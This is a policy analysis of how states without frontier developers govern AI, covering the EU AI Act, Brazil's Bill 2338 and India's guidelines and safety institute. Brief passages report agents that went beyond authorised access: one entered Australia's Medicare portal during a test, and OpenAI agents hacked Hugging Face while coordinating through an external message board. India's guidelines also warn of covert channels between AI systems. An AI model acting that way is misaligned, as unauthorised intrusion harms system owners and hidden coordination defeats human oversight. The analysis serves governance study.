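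A code of practice spells out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. Schwab and colleagues read the Act as letting a developer rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while reserving the formal presumption of compliance for official technical standards, which do not yet exist for these models. The OECD says that following the code also creates this presumption, but Schwab and colleagues' reading follows the text more closely. Even the EU lets developers do most of the testing themselves, and the Act does not require an outside evaluator.

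The EU AI Act covers foreign providers and deployers if someone uses their systems' output in the EU. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes the Act slightly inaccurately, as covering those whose systems have results for EU citizens. The rule depends on where the output is used rather than on citizenship, so it includes use by a Kenyan in Berlin but not by a German in Nairobi.

### Whether outsiders can influence frontier development

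Some people doubt that even the EU, with 450 million people and a law in force, can change how American companies develop models. In the January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that states without a frontier developer should stop trying. Leicht accepts that a rule about selling a model in Europe is formally different from a rule about training it. But if a company can meet the sales rule only by training differently, and cannot afford to lose Europe or build a separate product for it, the rule regulates development in practice.

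Leicht thinks this method worked for European privacy law because few politicians were paying attention. Officials settled the details quietly, companies built their systems around them, and by the time opposition formed, the rules were hard to remove. Leicht writes that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over." AI is now too prominent for its rules to be settled quietly. If a requirement becomes a serious burden, a developer can ask the American government for help, and European governments fear retaliation.

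Leicht also argues that a government has limited influence in Washington, and that any it uses on frontier rules is not available for its own security or economy. He would have it prepare for misuse, protect workers' incomes and adopt AI well. Leicht and Ball (2026) develop the last point in *The Race Worth Winning*, arguing that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

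In September the United States asked developers to withhold models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which supports Leicht's view of who has the power. His evidence on the European Act is weaker. Much of it concerns the Act's overall delays and unpopularity, and he concedes that these problems apply least to the rules on general-purpose models. He calls the code's safety chapter effective, and his main objection is that he expects Europe not to enforce it seriously once it becomes a burden to developers. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so the real test, a costly order that a developer wants to resist, may still be ahead. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in a recent briefing that many of the issues most important to developers remain unclear.

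Governing deployment also has limits. A rule for Indian banks does not bind a criminal abroad who uses a model to attack them, and only the developer can decide not to release a model that makes such attacks easy. Leicht proposes better defences, which India needs under any policy, but they cost money. In a forum discussion of the essay, Oladimeji objects that Leicht is essentially writing about Canada, the EU and Britain, which have working institutions and technical capacity. Kenya may find it easier to pass a rule about deployment than one about training, but still lack the inspectors to enforce it.

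### How far European rules travel

Many officials and researchers hoped that other countries would benefit from EU rules without having to enforce any. This is called the Brussels effect, though Greenleaf points out in *EU AI Act* that people use the term loosely. It can mean either that other governments copy the law or that companies follow it everywhere because that is simpler than running two systems.

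Other governments have not copied the EU's AI law much. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had AI laws resembling it and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. According to Schwab and colleagues, several countries have borrowed the EU's category of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but only Korea has also adopted its separate category for general-purpose models. The part that has spread is therefore the part that deals least with frontier developers. The record so far fits rather well with the looser process that Crum (2025) contrasts with the Brussels effect in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. In that process, the EU's law is one experiment among several and regulators learn from each other.

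One condition in the original theory is that companies can't easily divide the product by market; if they can, they don't have to follow the rules everywhere. Christoph (2026), in an essay that Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks AI is easy to divide. After the EU's privacy law, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed data, and keeping a weaker version for other countries made no economic sense. With AI, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full risk assessment, since a second set of paperwork costs little compared with building the model.

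Iradukunda (2025), writing for the ILINA Program, an African research group, concludes instead that the European code becomes its signatories' standard worldwide. Its safety measures apply to the model, not to the products built on it, so developers that signed it would have to make a separate model for each market to avoid applying them everywhere. Christoph partly agrees, making an exception for frontier models because their safeguards may require changes to the model itself. Whether the code's safeguards extend to other countries therefore depends on the particular measure.

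| Measure | Can the developer vary it by country? | What Kenya gets without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, but it is rarely worth the cost | The same model, which may refuse less reliably in Swahili |
| Filters on requests and answers | Easily | Whatever the developer leaves switched on |
| Tests before release | There is little reason to | Any repairs that follow, and the results if someone publishes them |
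| Protecting the weights from theft | No | The same protection as Europe |
| Documents and incident reports | Easily | Nothing, unless the developer or the EU shares them |

Christoph is right about documents and filters, and Iradukunda is right about training, tests and security. Even for those, the EU may deserve only part of the credit, since the leading American developers were testing their models for dangerous capabilities before the code existed. A developer can also withhold a model from the EU, as Meta did with some versions of Llama in 2024. Kenya would lose nothing, but it might receive a model that had never gone through the European process.

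The most useful thing for Kenya to request may be the evaluation evidence that developers prepare under the EU AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* argues that the Act makes developers produce this evidence in a form that other regulators could use. A developer that has already written a report for the EU can send it to Kenya at almost no cost, so a small state can win this kind of demand. Switzerland relies on the EU even more heavily. It has hardly any rules of its own on general-purpose AI, and an expert reviewer told Schwab and colleagues that this was because it counts on the Act's reach beyond the EU's borders.

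### American trade pressure

The American trade cases against Brazil and Indonesia began over digital rules other than AI law, but they involve tools that an AI regulator would need. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against practices that the United States considers unfair. The investigation covered digital trade and electronic payments, tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and deforestation. The digital trade complaint claimed that Brazil retaliates against American companies for refusing to censor political speech, which made the block and fines that had worked against X part of the trade dispute.

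The framework for a trade agreement with Indonesia, also from July 2025, did not mention AI rules either. Indonesia promised to let companies transfer personal data to the United States and to support a permanent ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions. These promises would not stop it from blocking a chatbot or asking for test results, but they would make it harder to require that a model's records about Indonesians stay in Indonesia.

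In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory towards American technology companies, a threat broad enough to cover AI law. A fine on OpenAI would be an obvious target. A rule about which models Indonesian banks may use would be less provocative, particularly if it applied equally to Chinese models. Governments should also check the source code clauses in any trade agreement they negotiate. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of trade but lets regulators ask for it in a specific investigation. A country that signed a similar clause without that exception might lose the power to inspect a model.

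### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Most states without a frontier developer already govern deployment, as Leicht recommends. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept documents that defined general-purpose AI or a subclass of it, or that addressed a risk specific to such models. They then recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or systems, prohibitions and incident monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing.

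Of the 382 provisions found in 101 documents, only 85, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of those and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. Brazil's high rank is a little misleading, because its binding provisions are in criminal, judicial and electoral rules that don't regulate developers. None of Britain's twelve binding provisions imposes a duty on a model's developer either.

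Of 136 government provisions on AI evaluation, six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in Korea. Ninety provisions allow or require organisations to assess themselves. Most of the 136 name a kind of test without stating what counts as passing.

The study also counted 127 prohibitions. Ninety ban a use, such as a deepfake of a candidate, 24 ban a capability and 13 ban a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. One would expect this of states that can punish users but not developers. The drawback of banning uses is that a regulator can punish a use only after someone has tried it, whereas it can test for a capability before release. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 per cent don't specify who would notice a breach.

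This is a working paper, and it contradicts itself in places. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the detailed findings include one in Korea. A table lists evaluation provisions for Taiwan, but according to the text it has none. The reference list labels a Brazilian judicial resolution "soft law", but the analysis counts it as binding. An AI model helped extract about 80 per cent of the records, and the researchers checked each one against the original text. None of these problems threatens the main finding, because binding law would still be rare if a few provisions were reclassified.

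The study does not cover Indonesia, or any defence or national security law, where governments may have put their strictest AI rules. It counts only what documents require, not what officials do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan may compel more than its score suggests, even though it has no binding provisions. The study also excludes court rulings, so a case like Brazil's suspension of X would not appear even if it had involved AI.

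### Gaps a government can close alone

Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can fix much of this without waiting for an international agreement, because the gaps are in domestic law. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority, so most assessments stay with whoever wrote them. A legislature can add a recipient in one sentence, and it can likewise name someone to watch for breaches of an existing ban. In 2026 the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, similarly added a certification scheme to its 2023 data protection rules.

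To be enforceable, a reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a penalty, but only three provisions in the study have both a deadline and a penalty. Nobody is responsible for combining reports from different developers and deployers, so a fault that appears in several models at once could look like a series of unrelated accidents. A national authority could combine the reports it already receives.

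The largest gap is that most public bodies that evaluate AI cannot act on what they find. Eleven jurisdictions have such a body, and only the EU's has that power. The others would achieve more by giving their findings consequences at home than by claiming legal power over foreign developers, which would be hard to enforce for the same reasons that a Kenyan fine is hard to collect. For example, if India's institute found that a model gave dangerous medical advice in Telugu, the law could bar public hospitals from buying products built on it until the fault was fixed. The government already controls what those hospitals buy, and the ban would give the developer a reason to respond.

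A country can also rely on another regulator's powers. Iradukunda suggests that governments keep their own databases of serious incidents, sorted by the European code's categories of harm, and share them with the EU's AI Office, which can order a developer to act. This would cost little and suits Kenya's position. But the Office has too few staff for its existing work, as Iradukunda acknowledges, and its job is to protect people in the EU. It would probably act on a flaw that also threatens them, but might do nothing about one that appears only in Swahili.

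### International agreements

A treaty could in theory reach a developer abroad by making its own government enforce the rule. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on the subject. Its duties concern AI in general rather than the capabilities of general-purpose models, so Schwab and colleagues left it out of their count. They found that the eight jurisdictions in their study that had negotiated or signed it gained no specific duty on such models by doing so. The convention also exempts national security. Brazil or Kenya could join for its human-rights protections, but joining would not give them test results from OpenAI.

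Britain has proposed an agreement closer to what these countries need. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. There is no agreed text yet, and the compact would cover most frontier developers only if both the United States and China accepted it. Brazil, India and Indonesia are members of the G20, while Kenya is represented there only through the African Union. They could ask for a clause requiring developers to tell any country whose systems their agents have entered. Giving this notice would be a small burden for developers and would have spared Australia most of its wait.

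## Brazil's bill on artificial intelligence

The Brazilian Senate approved Bill 2338 of 2023, a general law on AI, on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, must also vote on it before it can take effect. The bill would ban some uses of AI, regulate others as high-risk, and place separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. If the Senate's version became law, Brazil would join the European Union and South Korea in having binding rules for those developers. However, developers would assess their own models and would not automatically have to send the results to anyone, which makes the rules weaker than they appear.

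### From the 2023 draft to the Senate's text

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in May 2023. As rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes of the right-wing Liberal Party revised the bill and recommended which amendments to accept. His final version was looser than Pacheco's in some places and stricter in others.

| Subject | Original bill, 2023 | Senate text, December 2024 |
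|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check of a system's risk | Compulsory for every system | Optional, except for general-purpose and generative systems |
| General-purpose AI | A sentence on what the check must cover | A section of its own |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | High-risk | Banned |
| Autonomous weapons | Not mentioned | Banned, although the law exempts systems used only for national defence |
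| Harm from high-risk systems | Compensation without proof of fault | Existing civil and consumer law |

In *Complementação de Voto*, his report of 3 December 2024, Gomes explains that he made the preliminary check optional to encourage economic freedom. *Avulso do PL 2338/2023* (2023), the printed copy of the original bill, lists the mitigation of systemic risks among the principles for all AI. The Senate text changes that principle to refer only to "risks and damages" and makes systemic risk a category for general-purpose and generative systems.

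Article 13 of the Senate text bans AI meant to manipulate people into causing harm, exploit vulnerable people, predict crime from someone's personality or past, or help produce images of child sexual abuse. It also bans abusive social scoring by public bodies. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, but the exceptions are broad. One covers the recapture of fugitives, the stated purpose of the system that Buenos Aires abused.

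Article 14 lists twelve high-risk contexts, including power and water networks, hiring, university admissions, welfare, medical diagnosis and courts. A model's risk category depends on its use, so the same model can be high-risk in a hospital but not in a video game. The next table shows who must assess what. It uses "deployer" for the organisation the bill calls an *aplicador*.

| Duty | Who must do it | When | Who sees the result |
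|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check of an ordinary system | Nobody, but developers, distributors and deployers may | Before sale or use | The regulator for that sector, if it asks |
| Preliminary check of a general-purpose or generative system | The developer | No date given, but logically before release | Nobody automatically |
| Documents on a system with systemic risk | The developer | Before commercial release | Users get technical instructions and the public gets a summary of the training data |
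| Algorithmic impact assessment of a high-risk system | The developer or deployer that puts it on the market | Before release, with later updates | The sector's regulator, while the public sees the conclusions without trade secrets |
| Report of a serious incident | The developer, distributor or deployer | By a deadline that regulators still have to set | The sector's regulator |

An algorithmic impact assessment covers a system's effects on fundamental rights and the measures against any harm. Article 42's duty to report incidents covers danger to life, interruption of critical infrastructure, and serious damage to property, the environment or rights. But the duty does not take effect until a regulator defines the deadline and what counts as serious, so a slow regulator could delay it for years.

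### The duties on developers of general-purpose models

Under Article 29, the developer of a general-purpose or generative system must assess the system's expected risks, including any systemic risk. The bill defines systemic risk as possible adverse effects "with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". It sets no computing threshold, so a developer can dispute whether its system poses systemic risk.

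A company would probably fail if it argued, for example, that skill at finding software flaws is not in itself an effect on anyone's rights. Under Article 29, developers must apply the bill's criteria for high-risk systems, which include a high potential for systemic damage, "such as to cybersecurity". An attack on hospitals or power companies could also threaten the right to life.

A developer that finds systemic risk must meet the seven requirements of Article 30 before commercial release. Three of them concern dangerous capabilities and require the developer to describe the model, document the tests and analyses it used to identify and manage foreseeable risks, and document the risks it could not reduce. The other four cover lawful training data, a public summary of that data, energy use and clear technical instructions.

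Article 30 does not require developers to test for any particular danger, use an outside tester, or delay release when a test goes badly. A leading developer that already publishes a system card would have to do little more. Gomes's draft of 3 December also contained an Article 31, which required developers of generative AI to identify, analyse and mitigate foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and access to information. Mitigating risks is a stronger duty than documenting them, but its list of risks does not explicitly mention cyberattacks or weapons.

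The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, could also simplify or waive the duties on general-purpose systems, and would approve the codes of practice that developers may use to show they comply. It could therefore make this part of the law stricter or looser without further approval from Congress.

### Fines and starting dates

The natural reading of Article 50 is that

largest fine per violation = the smaller of R$50 million and 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil

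A company can be fined the maximum of R$50 million (between 9 and 10 million US dollars) only if its Brazilian revenue is at least R$2.5 billion. A company with Brazilian revenue of R$500 million could be fined at most R$10 million. The largest developers risk far larger fines in the EU. Article 50 also allows Brazilian regulators to suspend the development, supply or operation of a company's system, which could damage its business more than a fine.

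The bill's penalties would take effect long after its rules for general-purpose systems. Those rules take effect 180 days after the law's publication, but Article 50, which sets the penalties, takes effect only after 730 days. If Brazil published the law on 1 March 2027, developers would have to assess their models from the end of August 2027, but regulators could not penalize them under the law until the end of February 2029. A frontier model released between those dates would probably be obsolete before regulators could fine its developer under the law.

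### Who would enforce it

The bill assigns enforcement to a National System for Regulation and Governance of AI (SIA). Sector regulators, such as the central bank, would write and enforce the rules for AI in their own fields. The ANPD would coordinate them and supervise any business that has no regulator of its own. It would most likely supervise a company that sells a general-purpose model to every sector. The SIA also includes a committee of scientists and a council where regulators cooperate with one another and with civil society.

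The ANPD asked for a leading role, arguing in *PL 2338* (2024), its comments on a draft of the bill, that data protection already applies across both the public and private sectors. It has some experience confronting a large AI developer. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train generative AI, with a daily fine of R$50,000 if it didn't comply. Meta stopped, and the ANPD lifted the order at the end of August after the company agreed to a compliance plan. The case shows that a Brazilian authority can affect how a foreign company trains a model when the training uses Brazilians' data. But judging whether a model can attack a power grid takes different skills, and the ANPD would have to hire people who have them.

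The Senate could not safely create the SIA by itself. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president may introduce bills that create federal executive bodies or give them new tasks, and courts can strike down a law that breaks this rule even if the president has signed it. Gomes's draft of 3 December established the SIA directly, but the text that the Senate approved a week later only authorises the executive to establish it, which suggests that senators had noticed the problem.

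In December 2025 President Lula's government sent Congress a separate bill, PL 6237 of 2025, to create the system and assign the ANPD its role. This avoids the constitutional defect, but it makes the two bills depend on each other. If Congress passed only Bill 2338, developers could challenge the authority of the body that enforces it. If Congress passed only the government's bill, the new system would have few AI rules to enforce.

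### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the Senate's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, set up a special committee that spring. According to Congresso em Foco, he named Aguinaldo Ribeiro rapporteur, a role Ribeiro had also held for Brazil's tax reform, and Luísa Canziani became chair. The committee held twelve hearings between May and September 2025.

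By June 2026 Ribeiro still had no finished text. At a conference in Lisbon he argued for a "living law" on AI, as PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende 'Lei Viva' para IA* (2026) reports. On 9 June Motta postponed the vote and said progress depended on talks with the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). Motta had a practical reason to want an agreement first, because the bill began in the Senate. Any changes by the Chamber go back to the senators, who can reject them and keep their own wording.

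Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports that in July Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections. Ribeiro was still promoting the bill during the campaign in late August. There is no sign of a vote since then, so in early December 2026 Brazil apparently had two bills and no general AI law.

If the delay continues past 31 January 2027, when the current Chamber's term ends, newly elected deputies will take over and may want a new rapporteur or more hearings. The Chamber's special committees also end with the term. Both bills would remain pending, because the Chamber does not shelve proposals from the Senate or the president at the end of a term.

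### What divided the parties

The Senate's rapporteur, who belonged to the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro, reached an agreement with Lula's government, so the division was not simply between left and right. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, reports that the agreement came after a dispute over "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. Only four of the 81 senators recorded their opposition.

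Supporters of the bill wanted regulators to treat threats to information integrity as a ground for calling a system high-risk, because AI can spread falsehoods on a large scale. Opponents feared that officials would use this power to censor political speech. Gomes's draft of 3 December kept this ground, but the approved text omits it and states that only a separate law may regulate how AI moderates or recommends online content. Gomes had already removed content recommendation systems from the high-risk list, calling the earlier wording too generic.

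Copyright was the most direct conflict over money. The Senate text requires developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used, lets owners refuse the use of their works, and requires payment for commercial use in training. The amount depends partly on the developer's size and on how far the model's output competes with the originals. Foreign owners would qualify for payment only if their own country gave Brazilians equivalent rights. Writers and musicians argue that companies should not build a paid product from their work without paying them, particularly one that could replace them. Developers reply that negotiating with so many owners is impractical, and that training will move to countries that don't require payment. One senator proposed leaving copyright out of the bill, arguing that it was too complex for a general AI law.

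Industry's main objection was the cost of compliance. Brasil de Fato names the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among those who resisted the bill. They had a reasonable point about small companies, which would have had to assess even harmless products under the 2023 draft. Supporters answered that clear rules reduce legal uncertainty and so attract investment. The Senate loosened the assessment requirements but did not accept every request made in the name of innovation. Gomes rejected duty-free zones for data centres because cheap imports could hurt Brazilian equipment makers. *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) reports that Ribeiro later supported incentives for data centres but wanted them in a separate bill.

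Workers lost more in the negotiations. At industry's request, Gomes removed stronger labour protections from earlier drafts. Two senators from Lula's Workers' Party then proposed requiring a human to review automated decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Gomes rejected this and an opposing amendment to delete the labour guidelines altogether, arguing that the executive should develop the subject. Under the remaining guidelines, public authorities should limit job losses, support training and value collective bargaining. A dismissed worker cannot enforce these guidelines, but the bill does let people affected by high-risk systems, including systems used to dismiss staff, ask for a human review.

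### Frontier risks in the debate

*Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) examines the eleven hearings with outside speakers held by the Chamber of Deputies' special committee on artificial intelligence. The dominant topics were the balance between innovation and regulation, data centres, fundamental rights, copyright, and governance and digital sovereignty. Catastrophic misuse and loss of control hardly featured. Companies supplied 33 per cent of the speakers, government 28 per cent, civil society 22 per cent and the scientific community 15 per cent. At the hearing on national competitiveness, two-thirds of the speakers came from companies and the rest from government.

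Speakers at the hearings disagreed about whether the law should regulate the model, which they compared to an engine, or the finished product, which they compared to a car. This question matters for frontier models, and Rodrigues and colleagues list it among the choices that remained open. In the Senate, several amendments would have limited the duties on general-purpose AI to high-risk systems. Gomes rejected them because the text already confined those duties to systems with systemic risk, as Article 30 does. The rejection preserved the most relevant part of the bill, but the argument was about how many companies the duties would burden, not about what a frontier model might do.

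Someone may have raised these dangers, since a study of the main topics can miss a remark by a single speaker. Still, most of the bill's detail concerns decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job or a welfare payment. This focus follows Brazil's experience with data protection and consumer law. It also means deputies could weaken Article 30 to satisfy industry without much public attention, because the bill's defenders have concentrated on copyright and rights.

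### The rules already in force

Brazil's courts and elections have had binding AI rules while Congress has been debating the bill. Resolution 615 of the National Council of Justice, adopted in March 2025, requires courts to classify their AI systems by risk, assess the high-risk ones and keep a human responsible for every decision. It bans systems that predict crime from someone's personality or that rank people to judge whether their claims are plausible. Judges may use commercial chatbots as an aid, within limits on confidential data. The council can enforce these rules regardless of who made the model, because it supervises the courts.

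The Superior Electoral Court updated its campaign rules in March 2026. Campaigns must label synthetic material and may not use deepfakes to help or harm a candidate. A candidate who breaks the deepfake ban can lose their registration or seat. Nobody may publish new AI-made material that alters a candidate's image or voice from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The court also barred AI providers from letting chatbots recommend candidates, even to voters who ask.

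The rule on recommendations applies to companies such as OpenAI, but they can comply by adding a filter. The electoral court can act quickly because it both writes the rules for each election and judges violations. No Brazilian body has both powers over the training or release of a frontier model, and Bill 2338 would give the ANPD only part of that authority.

### A model that can attack a power company

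Suppose a Californian developer starts selling a general-purpose model in Brazil after the whole bill has taken effect, and the model can find and exploit flaws in a power company's software. Article 13 does not ban it. Article 14 does not make it high-risk either, because that article covers AI that helps run a power network, not AI that someone could use to attack one. Regulators could add a new high-risk category, but only after a public consultation and an analysis of the likely effects.

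Article 29 applies, so the developer must check for systemic risk. If it finds some, it can document its tests and the remaining risk under Article 30 and release the model lawfully. If it finds none, the ANPD could request the assessment, hear the company's defence, reclassify the system and order an impact assessment. The power to request the assessment belongs to sectoral regulators, but the ANPD would probably have it too, since it takes their role where no such regulator exists. A determined company could contest each step while customers were already using the model.

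In an emergency, Article 50 would let the ANPD impose preventive measures before a case ends if it has good reason to fear damage that is hard to repair. These measures could presumably include a temporary suspension of sales in Brazil, with a fine for disobedience. A suspension would do little to stop an attacker in another country, and it would take the model away from Brazilian engineers who could use it to find the same flaws first. The ANPD would usually protect the power company better by obtaining the developer's test results and passing them to the electricity regulator within days.

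The way the model reaches people also matters.

| Situation | What the Senate text offers |
|---|---|
| The developer sells the model in Brazil | A compulsory assessment, documents and a possible suspension |
| Only selected foreign partners can use it, as with Claude Mythos Preview | Probably nothing, because the developer has not put it on the Brazilian market |
| The developer publishes the weights | The same duties if the release is commercial, even under a free licence, but no way to recall copies |
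| An unreleased agent breaks into a Brazilian website during a test | Possibly the incident duty, despite the exemption for research |

An agent like the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal is the hardest case. Article 1 exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but requires tests in real conditions to comply with the law. The ANPD could argue that an agent with access to live government websites is operating in real conditions. A court might disagree, since the phrase may refer only to planned trials with real users. The Chamber could settle this by stating that the exemption ends when an agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system.

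The ANPD would also have to get foreign companies to respond to it. The Senate text does not require developers to appoint a representative in Brazil, and the court's dispute with X shows that this omission could matter. A large fine might also add to American trade complaints against Brazil, so the ANPD has reason to begin with requests that place little burden on developers.

Deputies could improve the bill considerably with three short changes: make developers send the Article 29 assessment to the ANPD before release, require a local representative, and have the penalties take effect on the same day as the duties. The ANPD could then approve the European code of practice as a way to comply, on condition that developers give it the safety reports they already prepare for the EU. Brazil would still depend on the developer's own tests, but officials would see the results before the model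 was released.

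## India's guidelines and its safety institute

India's government has so far asked AI developers to do voluntarily much of what Brazil's bill would require. The exception was a two-week period in March 2024, when it told companies to get its permission before releasing AI models they had not finished testing. Since then it has relied on guidelines, a safety institute without enforcement powers and promises from companies. In October 2026 the minister in charge said that AI's risks now justify a law, but by early December the consultation paper he promised was overdue.

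### The permission requirement of March 2024

On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent an advisory to online platforms. It said companies would need the government's explicit permission to offer people in India an unreliable or "under-testing" AI model, and would have to label the output as possibly wrong. The ministry also asked for a compliance report within 15 days. A national election was weeks away, and Google's Gemini had just angered ministers with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

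Founders and investors protested. On 4 March Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister, said that start-ups did not need permission. On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the requirements for permission and a report. It kept the requirement for a label, which was similar to the warnings most chatbots already carried.

On paper, the first advisory went further than the EU's AI Act, which lets developers release a general-purpose model without waiting for approval. But the ministry had not said what a model must do to get permission or how long a decision would take, and India had no safety institute to test models. The legal basis was also weak, because the ministry relied on rules for companies that carry other people's content, and it was unclear whether those rules covered a company whose model writes the content itself.

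### Why the drafters preferred guidance

MeitY published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the drafting committee, which worked from an earlier draft and more than 2,500 public comments. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". It preferred to regulate what people do with AI rather than the underlying technology, and to do so through the regulators that already oversee banks, hospitals and telecoms companies.

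Seven principles guide the approach: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The committee adapted them from a report for India's central bank. The third, which is the most distinctive, puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when all else is equal. That gives little guidance on a model that is both very useful and dangerous.

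Ravindran and colleagues favour guidance because India wants people to adopt AI quickly, regulators have limited capacity, and voluntary measures can produce evidence for later rules. They advise regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless these are necessary, which amounts to rejecting the March 2024 method. They expect some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matures, and their long-term plan includes new laws for new risks.

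The guidelines' main legal argument is that existing law already covers many of the risks. An annex matches Indian statutes to seven harms, including deepfake impersonation, misuse of personal data, misleading advertisements and discrimination in hiring. The list is illustrative, but all seven harms come from how someone builds or uses an AI product. None concerns a model that can hack a power company or help someone make a weapon, and no listed statute would require a foreign developer to test for either capability.

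The committee did find gaps. Indian law bans telling parents the sex of a foetus, to prevent selective abortion, and the committee worried that an AI model that reads medical scans could reveal it. It also wanted Parliament to update the Information Technology Act of 2000 (IT Act). The Act's broad definition of an "intermediary" covers search engines and cyber cafes but does not clearly cover chatbots.

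In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, stated that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". This is misleading because the Guidelines cannot forbid anything. A regulator needs power under another law to restrict deployment, as the table shows.

| Body | Role under the Guidelines | Power over a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
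| AI Governance Group | Coordinates policy across ministries and regulators | None of its own |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Advises the group on capabilities and risks | None |
| AI Safety Institute | Tests systems, drafts standards and advises regulators | None |
| MeitY | Leads on AI policy | Through the IT Act, mainly over online platforms |
| Sector regulators, such as the central bank | Write and enforce rules in their own fields | Indirect, through the companies they supervise |

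### Incidents and loss of control

The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents, which would draw on smaller databases run by regulators and other authorised bodies. Companies would report confidentially and without risking a penalty. CeRAI, the research centre Ravindran heads at IIT Madras, has proposed a dedicated authority to run the database. The promise of no penalties may persuade a hospital to admit that its diagnostic software failed, but it gives a developer no reason to disclose an embarrassing incident that nobody else knows about, such as an agent breaking into a government website.

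India's government discusses loss of control directly, while many others concentrate on products. Ravindran and colleagues warn that advanced systems might create covert ways to communicate and might work together in ways that worsen security problems. Something similar happened within a year, when the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face worked together through an external message board, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026).

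The committee's main safeguard is human approval at "critical decision points", so that a person can review or override an AI system before it does harm. Where people are too slow, as in high-speed share trading, it suggests circuit breakers and other automatic limits. It also wants monitoring, audit trails and reporting in critical sectors. The committee recommends a move to "require" human oversight, but the requirement applies only if a regulator writes it into a binding rule.

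An Indian power company could follow this advice by having an engineer approve any command from an AI agent that would cut power to a district. It would need to keep the list of commands requiring approval short. An engineer who received 500 requests a day and spent a minute on each would need more than eight hours, and would probably start approving them without reading them. Even a well-designed approval system would protect the company only from its own agents, because an outside attacker's agent would not have to go through it.

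### What the IndiaAI Safety Institute does

The government announced the institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which universities, research institutes and companies take on projects for a central office. The mission had already chosen eight projects on responsible AI, and it invited proposals on watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing tools and deepfake detection. The projects it later selected included a detector for cloned voices and a study of gender bias in models that advise farmers.

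This design is cheap and uses India's strong engineering schools. It suits research that takes a year or two, but is less suitable for testing a new model at short notice before release, which requires a permanent team.

The announcement gives no budget or staff numbers for the institute. When the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it allotted about 205 million rupees, or 2.5 million dollars, for five years to the part of the programme that now contains the institute. That was 0.2 per cent of the mission's budget. The government may have added money since, but the original sum is a quarter of the average safety institute budget given by Galdon Clavell and Magaard.

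Computing power is a smaller problem. By August 2025 the mission was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 high-end processors at subsidised prices. Sixteen would be enough to run many large open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that Indian companies are considering. The institute could therefore test those models thoroughly, which Kenya's team could not easily afford to do.

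The institute does not appear to have published a test of any frontier model, so there are no known terms for its access to one. MeitY used foreign models in 2026 to look for flaws in India's critical code, but this did not test the models themselves. In October, twenty months after the announcement, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times was still headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). The institute may have done confidential work, but other countries' institutes and the Indian public can't use results they haven't seen.

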